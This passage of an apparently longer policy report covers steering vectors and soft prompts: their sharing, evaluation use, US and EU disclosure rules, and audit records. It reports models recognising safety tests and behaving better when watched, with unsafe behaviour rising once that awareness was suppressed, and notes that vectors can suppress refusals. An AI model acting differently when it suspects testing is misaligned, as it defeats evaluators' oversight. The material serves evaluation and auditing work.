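Many people run open models on their own computers with a free program called llama.cpp. It supports steering vectors, which its developers call *control vectors*. Debian's *llama-cli* manual page lists options for loading a vector from a file, setting its strength and choosing the layers it acts on. Users can also load several vectors at once. The software includes a tool for making vectors, *cvector-generator*, and a later release added support for control vectors to the models that still lacked it.

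People share ready-made vectors on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. For example, gghfez's *gemma-3-control-vectors* offers vectors that change how two versions of Gemma 3 write fiction. In an example on the page, gghfez turned up the "nihilism" vector and asked for a short uplifting story about a girl walking home from work. The model wrote about a tired waitress who passes a child building a tower of plastic flamingos, "a monument to suburban despair". The page listed 308 downloads in the previous month. The page's example command starts llama.cpp as a server, so the person chatting with the model may not have chosen the vectors or know about them.

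Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that people had shared vectors for Llama 3, Mistral Large and several other models, but they describe the practice as small compared with the sharing of models. The practice has continued with newer models. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, a 2026 post by Goedecke, describes DwarfStar 4, a program that runs only that model and has steering built in. Its developer, antirez, uses steering and has begun using the local model for serious work that would otherwise go to Claude or GPT.

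Steering is less convenient in the software that companies use to serve many users at once. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports that vLLM, a major open-source program of this kind, doesn't let developers adjust activations, and introduces a plug-in that does. An earlier add-on, *EasySteer* (2025), ran 11.4 times as fast as a common steering library in its developers' comparison. A company that uses vLLM can add steering with these tools instead of building it from scratch, but their availability doesn't show how many companies use them in products.

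### Steering as a test instrument

Some laboratories and researchers use vectors only during testing, so users never talk to the steered model. One reason to use them in testing is that models sometimes recognise a safety test and may behave better because of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was aligned because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

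According to Mishra and colleagues, Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but unsafe behaviour increased when Anthropic used steering vectors to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. One vector produced a misalignment rate of 8%. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, but a vector can also weaken refusals as a side effect. Comparing this vector with others that disturb the model equally would help to separate the two explanations.

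Heidari and colleagues studied the same kind of vector in open models. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Steering towards the evaluator side made models say more often that they were being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Steering the other way didn't consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero.

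However, the direction hardly predicted which prompts would make an unsteered model mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of all six models, and in four of them it was no higher than for random directions. A vector can therefore change what a model says about being tested without measuring whether the model regards a particular prompt as a test. A laboratory that subtracts such a vector can't assume that the model now believes it is talking to a real user.

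Soft prompts can also serve as a test instrument. If testers fail to find a written prompt that brings out a dangerous ability, the model may still have that ability. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes training soft prompts of increasing length and recording how many vectors it takes to produce the behaviour. With $L(n)$ for the model's error with the best soft prompt of $n$ vectors, and $T$ for the error that counts as success, the distance to the behaviour is

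$$C = \min\{\,n : L(n) \le T\,\}$$

Nordby tested vector interventions on small models. When the task was to make a 70-million-parameter model repeat a string of nine tokens, one vector cut the error from 13.3 to 6.42, four cut it to 2.37, and 64 cut it to 0.005. Using 64 vectors did not improve the model's ordinary text prediction, which it had already been trained on.

A small distance suggests that the model already has the ability. A large one is harder to interpret, because training may have missed a shorter soft prompt, and a long soft prompt can itself contain much of the answer. The method requires the model's weights, so Nordby recommends it mainly for the laboratories and outside evaluators they authorise.

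### Research proposals and products

Researchers have also proposed vectors as permanent safeguards. In 2025, a group that included Anthropic researchers published *persona vectors* for traits such as sycophancy. Adding one during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning the trait, and developers remove the vector before deployment. In 2026, another group with Anthropic researchers described an *assistant axis*, a direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from others it can play. They limited how far activations could move along it, which made the model less likely to drift into a harmful role. A third group trained *defensive tokens*, a short soft prompt that helps a model ignore instructions hidden in a web page or document. These experiments used open models, so they don't show that any company uses the methods in a product.

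The evidence of deployment is better in a few other cases. In 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had strengthened one of the model's internal features. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also describe Ember, a paid service from Goodfire that let customers steer two Llama models with features from sparse autoencoders. In both cases, users could know that the model was steered.

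By contrast, Claude Fable 5's silent safeguards, described earlier, included steering vectors, so a developer of leading models was willing to use steering covertly in a product.

### What outsiders could do with a published vector

Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts that anyone can read. If Anthropic published a steering vector for Claude, outsiders couldn't test it, because the company doesn't release Claude's weights. Publishing the texts used to compute the vector would show its purpose but not its effects.

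A published vector is more useful to outsiders if the model is open, because anyone with a suitable computer can download the model and compare its answers with and without the vector. But publishing a vector that suppresses refusals would also help people who want to misuse the model, so a company may have good reason to show such a vector only to auditors.

Those auditors need more access than a chat window provides. Casper and colleagues, cited by Mishra and colleagues, argue that access to a model's inputs and outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. A company could keep the weights on its own servers and still let an auditor switch the vector on and off, change its strength or replace it with a random one. The auditor would also need some way to confirm that the tested system matches the one customers use.

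### What US purchasing rules require

The US government can demand information from AI companies as a condition of buying their products. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is the main guidance and applies to most federal purchases of language models. It expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it. Agencies must ask every vendor for a usage policy, a summary document such as a system card, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may ask for more if their planned use requires it.

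The memorandum doesn't mention vectors. Its list of things an agency may ask about includes system-level prompts that give "natural language instructions to the model". A soft prompt or steering vector contains no such instructions, so a vendor could fully answer a question about these prompts without mentioning either. The list also includes actions that affect the accuracy of outputs, which could cover a vector meant to make a model more truthful. These items are examples, so an agency can also ask about vectors directly.

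The wording is broader for vendors that sell another company's model. Agencies may ask them to disclose "additional controls" that modify the model's output, such as fine-tuning, filters and system prompts. A steering vector fits that description, so a reseller that added one would have to disclose it if asked about additional controls. That question would not cover an original developer that added the same vector.

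The Office also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. A vendor might say that a vector is equally sensitive. The agency could then ask for test results with the vector on and off, which would be more useful than the vector itself if the agency can't run the model.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memorandum into a contract clause. It doesn't mention vectors either, but several of its duties could apply to them:

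| Duty in the clause | Would it cover a vector? |
|---|---|
| Keep the system from systematically favouring a party or ideology by default | Yes, whatever causes the bias |
| Describe, on request, system prompts and safety policies that materially affect behaviour | Only if the vector counts as part of a safety policy |
| Give advance notice of material changes to the architecture, training data, safety policies or content-moderation settings | Unclear, since a vector may change none of these |
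| Describe, on request, modifications to another company's model and their expected effects | Yes |

The first duty matters because, as described earlier, vectors meant to reduce false statements also shifted models' political views. The contractor would be responsible for such a shift even if nobody intended it. The clause also requires contractors to test for political bias and to check every year that the system still complies. Those tests could reveal the shift only if the contractor runs them with the vector on, at the strength used in the product.

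Newer contracts may contain other terms. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, issued AI contract language in October ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives October 19 as the effective date of that language.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

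The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document how they designed, trained and tested those models. They must give this documentation to regulators on request, but the public has no general right to see it. For the most capable models, the documentation must also describe, where applicable, "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". A steering vector used to align a model seems to fit this wording, although the Act doesn't name the method.

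A company that adds a vector to someone else's model will probably not take on these duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A steering vector takes a tiny fraction of that. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a change matters, since a vector can stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

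### What an audit record should contain

The US documents and the AI Act do not specify what a useful description of a vector would include. Research papers are a better guide, because other researchers need the details to repeat an experiment. The table compares the study by Heidari and colleagues with the page for gghfez's fiction vectors. The page shows what information someone downloading a vector may have, though it was never meant to support an audit.

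| Entry | Heidari and colleagues | gghfez |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 16 pairs of prompts | Not on the page, which links to an earlier collection |
| Layers | Several, tested one at a time | Not stated |
| Strength | From −1 to 1, relative to the average length of the activations | Not stated, though the sample is labeled "too high" |
| Model version | Named models, including separate training stages of Olmo 3 | Two named versions of Gemma 3 |
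| Tests | 1,000 prompts, scored by another model | One sample story |
| Known side effects | Strengths at which answers became empty or garbled | None listed |

The record should identify the model's exact weights, including any compression, because the model's name alone is not precise enough. A company should update the record whenever the weights change. Heidari and colleagues computed the vector separately at successive stages of Olmo 3's training. After the first round of fine-tuning, the vector's direction barely changed (cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between stages), but its effect on the model's answers kept growing. An auditor who knew only that the model was "Olmo 3" could easily misjudge the effect of a given strength.

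The strength also needs a unit. Heidari and colleagues scale their vector so that a strength of 1 matches the average length of the activations at that layer. If another developer leaves the vector at its original length, a strength of 1 could produce a much smaller or larger change. The record should therefore include the vector file, or a digital fingerprint of it, and the token positions where the developer adds the vector.

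For a vector used in a product, the company should also list the conditions that switch it on, any other vectors active at the same time, and whether users are told. For each test, the company should give the prompts, the number of failures, and the results without the vector. It should list the side effects it looked for and didn't find, as well as those it found. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a blank entry means that the vector has no side effects or that nobody checked.

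A company could publish most of this record without releasing the vector or the model's weights. Outsiders couldn't verify the record, but they would know that the vector exists, which behaviours it is supposed to change and which tests to ask for. They could also compare successive versions of the record, as Willison does with Anthropic's system prompts, and ask why the company had raised the vector's strength or dropped a test.
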